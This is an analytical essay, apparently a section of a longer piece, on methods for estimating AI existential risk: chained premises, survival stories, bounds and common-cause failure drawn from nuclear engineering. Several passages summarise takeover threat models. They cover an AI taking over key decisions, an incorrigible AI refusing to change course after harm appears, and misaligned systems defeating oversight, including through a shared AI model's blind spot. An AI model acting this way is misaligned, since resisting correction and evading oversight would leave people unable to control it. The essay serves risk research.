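A forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain tends to choose probabilities near 50%. Soares observes that over n steps this pulls the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 1 in 64 (1.6%) for a six-step argument and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for a three-step one. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares suspects that it reflects the format more than the evidence.

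He also tested himself. His quick estimates for the six-premise version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%, compared with 77% for the three-premise version. Leaving out premise 2 should have made no difference, since he was certain of the incentives it describes. The six-premise result was eight points lower because he took a little off for doubt at each of the extra steps.

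Yudkowsky's advice to give up the method would not solve this problem. The traders' 75% for Trump corresponded to something like an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. A forecaster with good reasons can use such numbers. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. That claim needs several improbable events, and writing it as one step would not make it more likely. He regards three premises as close to the minimum for an argument about AI risk, since the technology has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

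The dispute started up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways in which things could turn out well:

- nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%)
- if it doesn't, better alignment methods do (70%)
- if those fail too, a near miss leads people to shut the systems down (60%)
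- if nobody does, the systems turn out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%)

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each number was conditional on everything above it failing.

Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed with the blogger, and especially with taking an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it from general experience without examining the particular case. To show where this can lead, Harms splits survival into a hundred yearly steps. If the chance of surviving superintelligent AI is 99% each year, which sounds suitably modest, the chance of surviving all hundred years is about 37%, leaving a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

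In this example, the bias lowers the estimated chance of survival instead of catastrophe, because breaking an argument into many steps lowers the probability of whatever conclusion they lead to. Soares gives a shorter version in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. If the probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith correctly objects that humanity might well survive without meeting all three conditions, but the same objection applies to chains that end in catastrophe.

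### Other routes, and what the chain rule guarantees

Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so he never faced the sixth stage as Silver had described it. When people treat an optional step as required, the product of the probabilities leaves out every case that skips that step.

This matters more for some chains than for others. Kaufman considered physical revival as an alternative to scanning and simulating a frozen brain, but he gave it less than 0.1% and left it out, so by his own estimate the omission made almost no difference. The 2.6% from Bentham's Bulldog leaves out much more. It covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger separately gives 8% to catastrophe through people misusing AI. The 2.6% therefore isn't comparable to an estimate of all AI risk.

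All of these faults are in the numbers that go into a chain or in how people interpret the product. The chain rule itself is sound, and if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps, the product is exact for any number of steps.

Neither side has much evidence about whether people can supply good enough numbers in practice. Yudkowsky relied on two examples, one of which was cryonics, and no one yet knows whether cryonics will work. Kaufman asked for more cases and offered one from business. Companies routinely predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step, which he says works much better than guessing the overall share. But a company can count the customers who reach each step and see how many go on to the next, so its numbers are conditional from the start. No such counts exist for Carlsmith's premises, so Kaufman's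 example gives much less support to multiplying conditional probabilities there, where people have to imagine the conditions.

### People also overestimate conjunctions

Laboratory research gives a reason to be wary of judging a scenario's probability as a whole rather than step by step. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People judged the combined probability to be too close to that of the individual events, so they overestimated conjunctions (all the events happening) and underestimated disjunctions (at least one happening). For example, if seven independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all seven happen is only 48%, but the 90% makes it feel higher.

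Later research supports the finding. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* describes overestimation as typical for conjunctions. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* recounts the most famous demonstration, in which people read a description of a woman called Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They consistently judge it more likely that she is both a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the first can't be more likely than the second.

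Yudkowsky warns that probabilities for conjunctions come out too low and Bar-Hillel found them too high, but these claims are compatible because they concern different procedures. Bar-Hillel's participants judged the combination by intuition, whereas Silver guessed the probability of each part and multiplied them. A detailed story about AI takeover can therefore seem too likely to someone who judges it as a whole, and come out as too unlikely when the same person splits it into cautious percentages. Carlsmith sensed the risk of overestimation in his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

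Practice is unlikely to stop people from overestimating the probability that several events will all happen. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of the individual events. Their estimates for the combinations then tracked the true values more closely but remained too high. Memory aids that kept the separate probabilities in view reduced the overestimation, which supports writing a chain down, at least when the separate probabilities are accurate.

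### Checking a chain

An assessor can test a chain without knowing the right answer, because the faults above leave inconsistencies behind.

One way to check a compound estimate is to merge some of its steps and estimate them afresh. Any future in which all six of Carlsmith's premises are true also satisfies the three premises of his shorter version, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high. It gives 4.6%, slightly below the 5.1% from the six premises. This gap could be due to rounding, since raising the last premise of the shorter version from 20% to 23% would remove it, but a much larger gap would have suggested that the estimates were inconsistent.

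Merging steps can also reveal an implied probability that nobody stated. The three middle steps in the review by Bentham's Bulldog have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, which multiply to 3.6%. These estimates imply that if people build superintelligent agents, there is a 96.4% chance that ordinary training, better methods or a timely shutdown will save humanity. Someone who finds the separate chances of success (70%, 70% and 60%) reasonable might doubt the combined 96.4%, and would then have to revise at least one of the three.

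Stating the argument in reverse makes an assessor look at the good outcomes. Carlsmith did this in his appendix, mainly because people may feel that doubting a claim is more respectable than believing it, whatever the claim. His numbers imply the following ways of avoiding the scenario by 2070:

| How humanity avoids the scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| APS systems are not feasible | 35.0% |
| They are feasible, but there are no strong incentives to build them | 13.0% |
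| Incentives exist, but aligned systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% |
| Alignment is hard, but power-seeking never does $1 trillion of damage | 7.3% |
| It does, but humanity is not permanently disempowered | 8.1% |
| Humanity is disempowered, but this is not an existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| Total | 94.9% |

A reader can now ask whether a 31.2% chance of being saved by manageable alignment seems right, which is harder to judge from the original 40%. But Soares points out that reversing the argument does not remove the pull towards middling numbers, because a 5% chance of catastrophe becomes a 95% chance of avoiding it. He recommends also writing a separate chain for survival, like his three requirements above, and trying to reconcile the two.

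It also helps to estimate the probability of the conclusion directly, preferably before multiplying the conditional probabilities. Suppose the direct estimate is 15% and the product is 5%. Both may be right if the direct estimate includes routes that the chain leaves out. If they cover the same routes, at least one is wrong, and the assessor has to decide whether a vivid story made the direct estimate too high or the conditional probabilities were too low because they didn't fully account for the earlier steps having happened.

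The last test is to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. The assessor pictures a time some years from now when APS systems are on sale and every large company wants them, instead of writing "given premises 1 and 2", and asks how worried they would be about the remaining steps. Carlsmith recommends something like this in his 2023 essay, because he had found that dangers he accepted in the abstract did not feel real to him. The answer also sets a minimum for today's estimate. Someone who gives the first two premises a 52% chance, and would put the risk at 20% on hearing that both had come true, must already put it at 10.4% or more (52% × 20%).

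## Scenarios that can come about by several routes

Carlsmith's chain describes one route to an AI catastrophe, and he added a percentage point or two for cases that did not quite fit it. Many scenarios have several routes and no obvious main one. For example, an engineered pathogen could escape from a laboratory, or terrorists could release it. To find the probability of the whole scenario, an assessor has to add up the probabilities of its routes without double-counting futures in which more than one occurs.

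### Adding up routes that overlap

Sometimes routes overlap by coincidence, when two separate disasters happen in the same period. Ord's eleven probabilities add up to 19.0%, and if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%. His own estimate of the total risk is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. These differences are trivial when each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

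A larger overlap can arise when one event fits two headings. Suppose an assessor gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and engineered pandemics 3%, and a third of the pandemic risk comes from terrorists who use AI to design the pathogen. If the 10% already includes those cases, they have to come off the total:

Simple sum: 10% + 3% = 13%  
Without the double count: 10% + 3% − 1% = 12%

The formula for independent events would have taken off only 0.3 percentage points (10% × 3%), because it treats the overlap as pure coincidence.

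The alternative is to define the routes so that they cannot overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways. Four cover deaths intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, and the fifth covers unintended deaths. The split between intended and unintended deaths covers every case. However, a government and an AI system could both intend to kill, so anyone assigning probabilities to the pathways would need a rule for shared intentions, such as counting only whoever formed the intention first.

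A more general method is to put the routes in order and count each one only where the earlier ones have not happened:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

The order makes no difference to the total, but it does affect how much of the total each route receives.

### Two routes through an AI takeover

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use this method for two routes to "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both routes begin with transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. Their formula has four probabilities:

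- p₁: transformative AI arrives within the chosen period
- p₂: it takes over the most important decisions, given that it arrives
- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing, given that it takes over
- p₄: it is not corrigible, given that it takes over with good goals

A corrigible AI, in this sense, can correct its goals when new facts show they were mistaken, and keep them from being corrupted as it improves itself. An AI without this ability might start out well and still end in disaster. For example, it might pursue economic growth that people wanted, then refuse to change course when the growth began to cause severe climate change.

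The formula adds the two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With 50% for every probability:

Bad goals from the start: 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%  
Good goals that later fail: 50% × 50% × 50% × 50% = 6.25%  
p(doom) = 12.5% + 6.25% = 18.75%

The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the routes from overlapping. Without it, the second route would include systems whose goals were bad from the start, and the total would be 25%.

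Growiec and Prettner chose several sets of inputs to match the overall estimates of well-known people. They stress that the inputs are only illustrations, and that to their knowledge nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities separately. Three of the sets have similar totals:

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Bad goals from the start | Good goals that later fail | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
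| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 9.0% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 15.2% |

In the middle row, bad initial goals account for 9 percentage points of the risk. But if researchers solved that problem, reducing p₃ to zero, p(doom) would fall by only 4.5 points, to 15%, because half of the systems that would have had bad goals would start with good ones and fail later. When one route can replace another, the probability of a route is greater than the reduction in risk from eliminating it.

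The formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people, and Growiec and Prettner accept that the total risk from AI is therefore higher. The formula also assumes that every takeover by a misaligned or incorrigible AI ends in doom. If only 80% of takeovers did, the formula's total would be multiplied by 80%, falling from 18.75% to 15%.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, an article that first appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025, work in the opposite direction. They list the ways in which humanity could survive AI and ask how likely it is that all of them fail. They have four "survival stories":

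- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If these are the only ways to survive, doom is the failure of all four, and the chain rule gives its probability:

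P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails)  
× P(cultural plateau fails | technical plateau fails)  
× P(alignment fails | both plateaus fail)  
× P(oversight fails | both plateaus and alignment fail)

The stories can overlap without making the total probability wrong. Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity to a castaway who could be rescued by either of two boat companies. Both might send a boat, but to work out the chance of rescue, the castaway only needs to know the chance that the first company sends one and the chance that the second does if the first doesn't.

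They raise objections to every story. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which makes a technical plateau doubtful. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing. Powerful systems would have reasons to compete with people for resources and control. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks add up over the few thousand years under consideration.

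They do not settle on a single estimate, but they think the probability of doom is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. Keeping the probability of doom below 5% then requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. Given the objections, they think few people are entitled to that much confidence.

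They also calculate the result for several imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

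Each of the four middle columns gives a story's chance of success, given that the stories to its left have failed. Small changes in these chances greatly affect the probability of doom. If the moderate optimist raised every 50% to 60%, it would fall to 2.6%, and if they lowered every 50% to 40%, it would rise to 13.0%.

Two of the article's comparisons contain errors. For a forecaster who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, the article reports a probability of doom of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 31.6%; reaching 24% would take a fifth story. Cappelen and colleagues also describe the strong optimist's chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio between the two chances of doom. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99%, about three times as high as the pessimist's 34.4%.

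### Ways to survive that are not on the list

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. Dung describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives, but people might control none of these systems, so this is at best an odd case of oversight. Dung compares it to the present, in which no single person is powerful enough to destroy humanity and large groups who wanted to would struggle to coordinate.

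One could try to complete the list by adding a fifth story called "anything else", or by defining oversight broadly enough to include rival AI systems. Dung replies that the list would then be complete only in name. A forecaster who never thought about rival systems when estimating oversight will still give too low an estimate, and nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of a category whose contents they cannot imagine.

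The survival-story method overestimates the probability of doom if it omits any survival stories, so Dung regards its estimate as an upper bound. A chain of premises like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the upper bound in principle and are willing to add rival AI systems as a fifth story. They doubt that those systems would make humanity safe, since misaligned ones might easily destroy people even with aligned ones around. They also doubt that their list leaves out much. Similarly, someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be strange if the friend stayed away for some other reason.

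The comparison is a weak one, because people know from long experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI. But it does show what the disagreement is about. The full formula has one more factor:

P(doom) = P(all listed stories fail) × P(all unlisted stories fail | all listed stories fail)

If the unlisted stories have a 20% chance of saving humanity when the listed ones fail, the moderate optimist's estimate of the chance that humanity is destroyed falls from 6.25% to 5%. Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction if the listed stories fail is close to 100%.

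In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that nobody knows the chance of "anything else". A forecaster with no information might put it at 50%, which halves 6.25% to 3.1%. If the forecaster then learned that the category contained four separate stories and gave each of them 50%, the answer would fall to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the probability of doom probably has no definite value or range without some assumption about the unknown stories.

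That conclusion goes a little too far. The last factor cannot exceed 100%, so unlisted stories can only lower the estimate. If the four original probabilities are right, 6.25% remains an upper bound however many stories are missing. Grossi's argument does show that the survival stories cannot provide a lower bound.

### When one attempt at safety affects another

Cappelen and colleagues present their stories as a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only if every layer fails. Grossi thinks such a tidy sequence poorly represents a world in which the layers affect one another.

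Half of the possible methods of oversight might rely on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, those methods are unavailable, and a forecaster who started from 50% should give oversight only a 25% chance of working. The probability of doom then rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If a third of the methods rely on aligned AI and another third on a ban, only a third remain once both have failed, and the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

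Grossi accepts that the formula is unchanged, since it already uses the chance that oversight works after everything else has failed. Someone who gave 50% with that condition in mind does not need to correct it. The argument applies to people who give 50% because they have no idea, and it depends on dividing probability equally among unknown possibilities, a principle Grossi admits is controversial.

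Grossi's example of a failed ban is harder to deal with. In it, governments try to stop AI research after a serious accident, and the research loses its funding. Powerful AI arrives anyway, more slowly and mostly through systems improving themselves, and by then the tools for controlling it are out of date. Something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged the research that could have produced safer reactors.

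The formula can handle this, but only if the forecaster separates a world that tried a ban from one that didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that powerful AI is technically possible and alignment would fail. An attempted ban has a 30% chance of working, but if it fails, the chance that oversight also fails goes up from 40% to 60%:

No attempt at a ban: 100% × 40% = 40% chance of doom  
Attempted ban: 70% × 60% = 42% chance of doom

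Attempting a ban raises the risk slightly, although a ban that worked would have saved everyone. If the attempt had a 40% chance of working, it would lower the risk to 36%. A single set of four probabilities doesn't show this choice, because each figure averages over worlds where people tried a ban and worlds where they did not.

### Asking how people reach safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a related complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. He thinks that asking how a catastrophe would happen, as Carlsmith does, leads people to underestimate the risk. He prefers to ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He compares this to strategy board games, where players often work towards a position from which they can be confident of winning.

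His main reason is the number of people and organisations involved. Readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But humanity is safe only if every developer, including those who have not started yet, avoids deploying such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause one is about 40%. Some of Carlsmith's premises may therefore deserve very high probabilities, which people are reluctant to give because they sound overconfident.

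Lifland agreed with Carlsmith's probabilities for the first and last premises, but gave much higher ones for three of the four in between and a slightly higher one for the second premise:

65% × 90% × 75% × 90% × 80% × 95% = 30%

He put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%. He reached 30% using Carlsmith's premises, so the format does not necessarily lead to a low estimate when the person using it is alert to the problem.

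Carlsmith replied that asking about a nearly ideal future would be too broad for his report, because it would bring in misuse of obedient AI, disappointing but survivable futures, and risks unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where nobody deploys dangerous systems. Lifland accepted that the other risks were outside the report's scope, but still thought it worth asking which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

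### Long lists of routes

Counting developers or routes can also make a risk look too large. The multiple-stage fallacy makes an outcome look unlikely by multiplying many cautious probabilities. A long list of routes can make an outcome look likely in much the same way. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe and each really has a 1% chance, but an assessor gives each one 5% because that sounds modest:

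True total: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%  
Assessor's total: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

Lists of survival stories have the same weakness, except that they inflate the chance of survival. If each story has a 20% chance of coming true given that the earlier ones fail, ten stories leave a 10.7% chance of doom and twenty leave 1.2%. Someone can therefore bring the estimated risk close to zero just by adding more stories and giving each one 20%.

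People rarely write out such a calculation. They usually just say that something could happen in many ways and let the listener conclude that it is likely, which leaves no numbers to check. The number of ways proves very little about how likely the event is, since there are hundreds of ways to die on a given day and nearly everyone survives it.

A long list of routes is misleading only if the probabilities on it are too high, and some outcomes do have many likely causes. When Bar-Hillel asked people to judge the overall probability of events that could happen in several ways, they tended to underestimate it, so estimating the total without adding up the routes is no safer. A better check is to merge some routes and estimate them again. Critch and Tsimerman's five pathways cover the same deaths as the single heading "AI kills almost everyone", so someone who gives that heading 10% and each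 pathway 4%, for a total of 20%, needs to revise at least one of those estimates.

### Bracketing the answer

Dung recommends using both methods, so that omissions on one side do not go unnoticed. Suppose an assessor puts catastrophe through misaligned AI at 6% and catastrophe through deliberate misuse, with no overlap, at 3%. The same assessor thinks the four survival stories have failure probabilities of 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, each given that the earlier ones have failed:

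Lower bound: 6% + 3% = 9%  
Upper bound: 80% × 70% × 60% × 50% = 16.8%

The assessor has not explained what happens in the remaining 7.8% of futures, where none of the listed stories saves humanity and none of the listed routes destroys it. Thinking of another route to catastrophe raises the lower bound, and thinking of another way to survive lowers the upper bound. For example, a fifth story with a 25% chance of success would lower the upper bound to 12.6%.

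These are bounds only if the probabilities behind them are right, because the method guards against missing routes but not bad estimates. If the assessor had cautiously chosen 50% for each survival story, the upper bound would have been 6.25%, below the lower bound of 9%. Dung points out that such a conflict is useful because it proves that at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement between the bounds is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right, since one mistaken picture of AI can distort both calculations.

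Both bounds also have to describe the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 6.25% of the moderate optimist, who is an imaginary forecaster, therefore can't serve as lower and upper bounds on the risk from AI. Carlsmith's figure covers only the years to 2070, while the survival stories cover thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues also count a future as survival if AI rules politically but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their own lives, which Carlsmith might count as disempowerment.

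Even a wide probability range can be enough to rank one risk against another. If the average losses are equal, a risk with a probability between 9% and 16.8% ranks above one between 1% and 4%, wherever the true values lie. It can't be ranked against a risk between 7% and 12% until someone narrows the ranges enough that they no longer overlap.

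## How dependence between steps and safeguards changes the ranking

Two assessors can agree on the probability of every step in a scenario and still differ tenfold on the probability of the whole scenario, because one treats the steps as independent and the other doesn't. Whether this difference changes the ranking depends on how the steps combine and how close the other scenarios are in expected value.

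### Three steps with a hidden factor

Suppose a scenario has three steps, all of which depend on how hard some technical problem is. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if the problem is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Given the difficulty, the steps are independent of one another. Nobody knows which it is, and the odds are even, so each step considered alone has a 50% chance.

Treating the steps as independent: 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%  
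Treating hard and easy separately: 50% × 90%³ + 50% × 10%³ = 36.5%

The second line is correct. It applies the law of total probability, conditioning on the problem's difficulty, and nearly all of the 36.5% comes from the hard case.

The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 90% when the first step happens, and to 98.8% when the second happens too.

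Second step, given the first: 90% × 90% + 10% × 10% = 82%  
Third step, given the first two: 98.8% × 90% + 1.2% × 10% = 89%  
All three: 50% × 82% × 89% = 36.5%

An assessor who multiplies 50% by itself for three steps gets 12.5%. Each step may have a 50% probability on its own, but the calculation should use the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have occurred. If those conditional probabilities are high enough to bring the total above 20%, the scenario should rank above an equally severe rival with a probability of 20%, whereas the assessor's figure ranks it below.

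The size of the error depends on how strongly the hidden factor affects the steps. In every row below, each step still has a 50% chance when considered alone:

| Chance of each step if the problem is hard | If it is easy | Assuming independence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| 70% | 30% | 12.5% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 12.5% | 26.0% |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
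| 99% | 1% | 12.5% | 48.5% |

A weak common factor therefore causes fairly little error over three steps, but the error grows with the length of the chain. If a common factor makes ten steps either all 90% likely or all 10% likely, with equal chance, multiplying their unconditional probabilities gives 0.1%, while the correct probability is 17.4%.

If any one of the three events is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same factor lowers the total probability of catastrophe. That probability would be 87.5% if the events were independent, but it is 63.5% because they tend to occur together or not at all.

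### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

An assessor who has no idea how events are related can still put limits on the answer. The Fréchet bounds, which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935, use only the separate probabilities. For n events:

- **All of them happen:** the probability is at most the smallest of the separate probabilities. It is at least their sum minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative.
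- **At least one happens:** the probability is at least the largest of the separate probabilities. It is at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is larger.

Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, each safeguard fails in 100. If all three fail in the same 100 futures, the joint probability is 10%. If no future contains all three failures, it is zero. If the failures are independent, all three occur together in one future, which makes the joint probability 0.1%, a hundredth of the upper limit.

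The bounds are much tighter when every event is likely. If three steps each have a 90% chance, the chance that all three happen is between 70% and 90%, or 72.9% if they are independent. The bounds are also fairly tight for alternative routes. Two routes with probabilities of 3% and 1% give a total between 3% and 4%, so an assessor comparing that scenario with one at 6% can ignore dependence between the routes. The bounds are wide when a scenario requires several unlikely events to all happen, such as the failure of several good safeguards.

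### Common-cause failure in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades because reactors rely on redundancy, meaning several pumps, valves or power supplies that can each do the same job. Zio (2025), an engineer who lectures on risk analysis, warns that analyses that leave out dependent failures grossly underestimate risk, because these failures can defeat all the redundant barriers.

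In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared cause. Zio's example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged cables serving several safety systems. In a cascading failure, one component fails and the extra load makes the others more likely to fail, as in the 2003 blackout across the north-eastern United States.

The shared cause can be one person's mistake. In *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, Samanta and Mitra (1981) describe an operator who tests three backup pumps one after another each month and might leave the valves closed on all three. If a small coolant leak followed and nobody intervened, the reactor core would melt.

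The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the accident risks of commercial reactors. For dependent failures, it worked out an upper and a lower limit and usually took their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The upper limit assumed total dependence and the lower one assumed independence. For three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time:

P(all three fail) = √(10% × 0.1%) = 1%

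The lower limit is above the Fréchet bound of zero because the method does not allow for failures that make one another less likely. Samanta and Mitra report criticism that the geometric mean is an arbitrary choice. They add that an absurdly low lower limit can make the estimate too low.

Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced the other widely used method, the beta factor, which he developed for gas-cooled reactors. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which defeats all the redundant components at once. Fleming worked with failure rates over time. For n similar safeguards that each fail with probability p, the corresponding approximation is:

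P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The first term is the chance that the shared cause strikes, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail separately. With three safeguards, p = 10% and β = 0.1:

P(all three fail) ≈ 1% + (9%)³ = 1.07%

The shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures, but it makes the safeguards more than ten times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

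The two methods nearly agree here, but their estimates differ much more when safeguards are more reliable. If each safeguard failed only 0.1% of the time, the geometric mean would give a joint failure probability of one in a million, while a beta factor of 0.1 would give about one in 10,000.

The beta factor is easy to use because it adds only one number. But Rausand points out in *Common Cause Failures* that it assumes a shared cause defeats either every component or just one. Real causes can defeat several components but not all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something disables two of the three safeguards, and the third still fails independently 10% of the time. All three then fail about 0.5% of the time. Leaving the partial cause out of a beta-factor calculation would miss this risk, and counting it as a cause that defeats all three would overstate the risk tenfold.

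### Two scenarios that change places

Suppose scenario X has a probability of 1%. Scenario Y begins with a trigger that has a 60% chance of happening, and it ends in catastrophe only if all three safeguards fail. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing once the trigger occurs. Both scenarios have the same average loss, so the more probable one ranks first.

If the safeguards are independent:

P(Y) = 60% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.06%

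X is almost 17 times as likely. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that one cause defeats all three safeguards, so β is 0.2. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time in total, 2% through the shared cause and 8% by itself:

P(Y) = 60% × [2% + (8%)³] = 1.2%

Y now outranks X, although the probability of the trigger and the reliability of each safeguard are the same as before. The order changes when the chance of the shared cause reaches about 1.6%:

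| Chance that one cause defeats all three | β | P(all three fail) | P(Y) | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.10% | 0.06% | X |
| 1.0% | 0.10 | 1.07% | 0.64% | X |
| 1.6% | 0.16 | 1.66% | 1.00% | Level |
| 2.0% | 0.20 | 2.05% | 1.23% | Y |
| 10.0% | 1.00 | 10.00% | 6.00% | Y |

Data from reactors would not settle this comparison, because the estimates of beta that Samanta and Mitra cite for six types of component cluster between 0.1 and 0.2, and the ranking switches at 0.16. Rausand describes an industrial checklist that produces values from 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors, which would leave X ahead. The geometric mean also leaves X ahead, since it puts Y at 0.6%. According to the *Reactor Safety Study*, accuracy to within about a factor of ten is sufficient for risk assessment, but here a factor of two in the chance of a shared cause can change the ranking.

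Using any of these numbers for a treaty or a company's safety team would be hard to justify. Beta had similar values for very different components, and some engineers took this as a sign that it measured something fundamental. Samanta and Mitra report that others rejected this inference even within nuclear engineering.

Many rivals can be ranked against Y without estimating beta. The Fréchet bounds imply that Y's safeguards fail together at most 10% of the time, so Y's probability cannot exceed 6%. Any scenario above 6% therefore ranks ahead of Y, however dependent the safeguards are. If failures do not make one another less likely, Y's probability is also at least 0.06%, and any scenario below that ranks behind it. An assessor needs to consider shared causes only for rivals between 0.06% and 6%.

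The trigger can be a shared cause too. A world war might start the scenario and also distract the governments that run all three safeguards. An assessor who takes the 10% failure rates from peacetime would then be using the wrong conditional probabilities. If the war raised each failure rate to 30% and the safeguards were otherwise independent, Y would have a probability of 1.6% (60% × 30%³) and would outrank X.

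Dependence also limits how much another safeguard helps. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails 10% of the time cuts Y from 0.06% to 0.006% if all four are independent. If the 2% cause would defeat the fourth safeguard as well, Y only falls from 1.23% to 1.20%. A less reliable safeguard would help much more if the shared cause could not defeat it. For example, an independent safeguard that fails half the time would cut Y to about 0.6%.

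### Looking for a shared cause

Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why the others were exposed to the same cause. To find coupling factors, he recommends looking for similarities between redundant items, such as the same design, software, location, maintenance staff or procedures. The industrial checklist turns this into about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of technology, and training.

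The search for shared weaknesses should include the people who design and maintain the safeguards. Samanta and Mitra list design defects, manufacturing errors and mistakes in testing or maintenance among the causes of dependent failures. Three safeguards in different countries can share a weakness if the same consultants designed them.

Dependence is a particular concern when safeguards share software. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, observe that joint hardware failures are often spread out in time, which gives operators a chance to notice the first. Identical programs running in identical backup systems can all fail at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a similar concern about institutions that depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. If a company, an outside auditor and a regulator all use one AI model to check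 other models for dangerous behaviour, a blind spot in the shared model could defeat all three safeguards.

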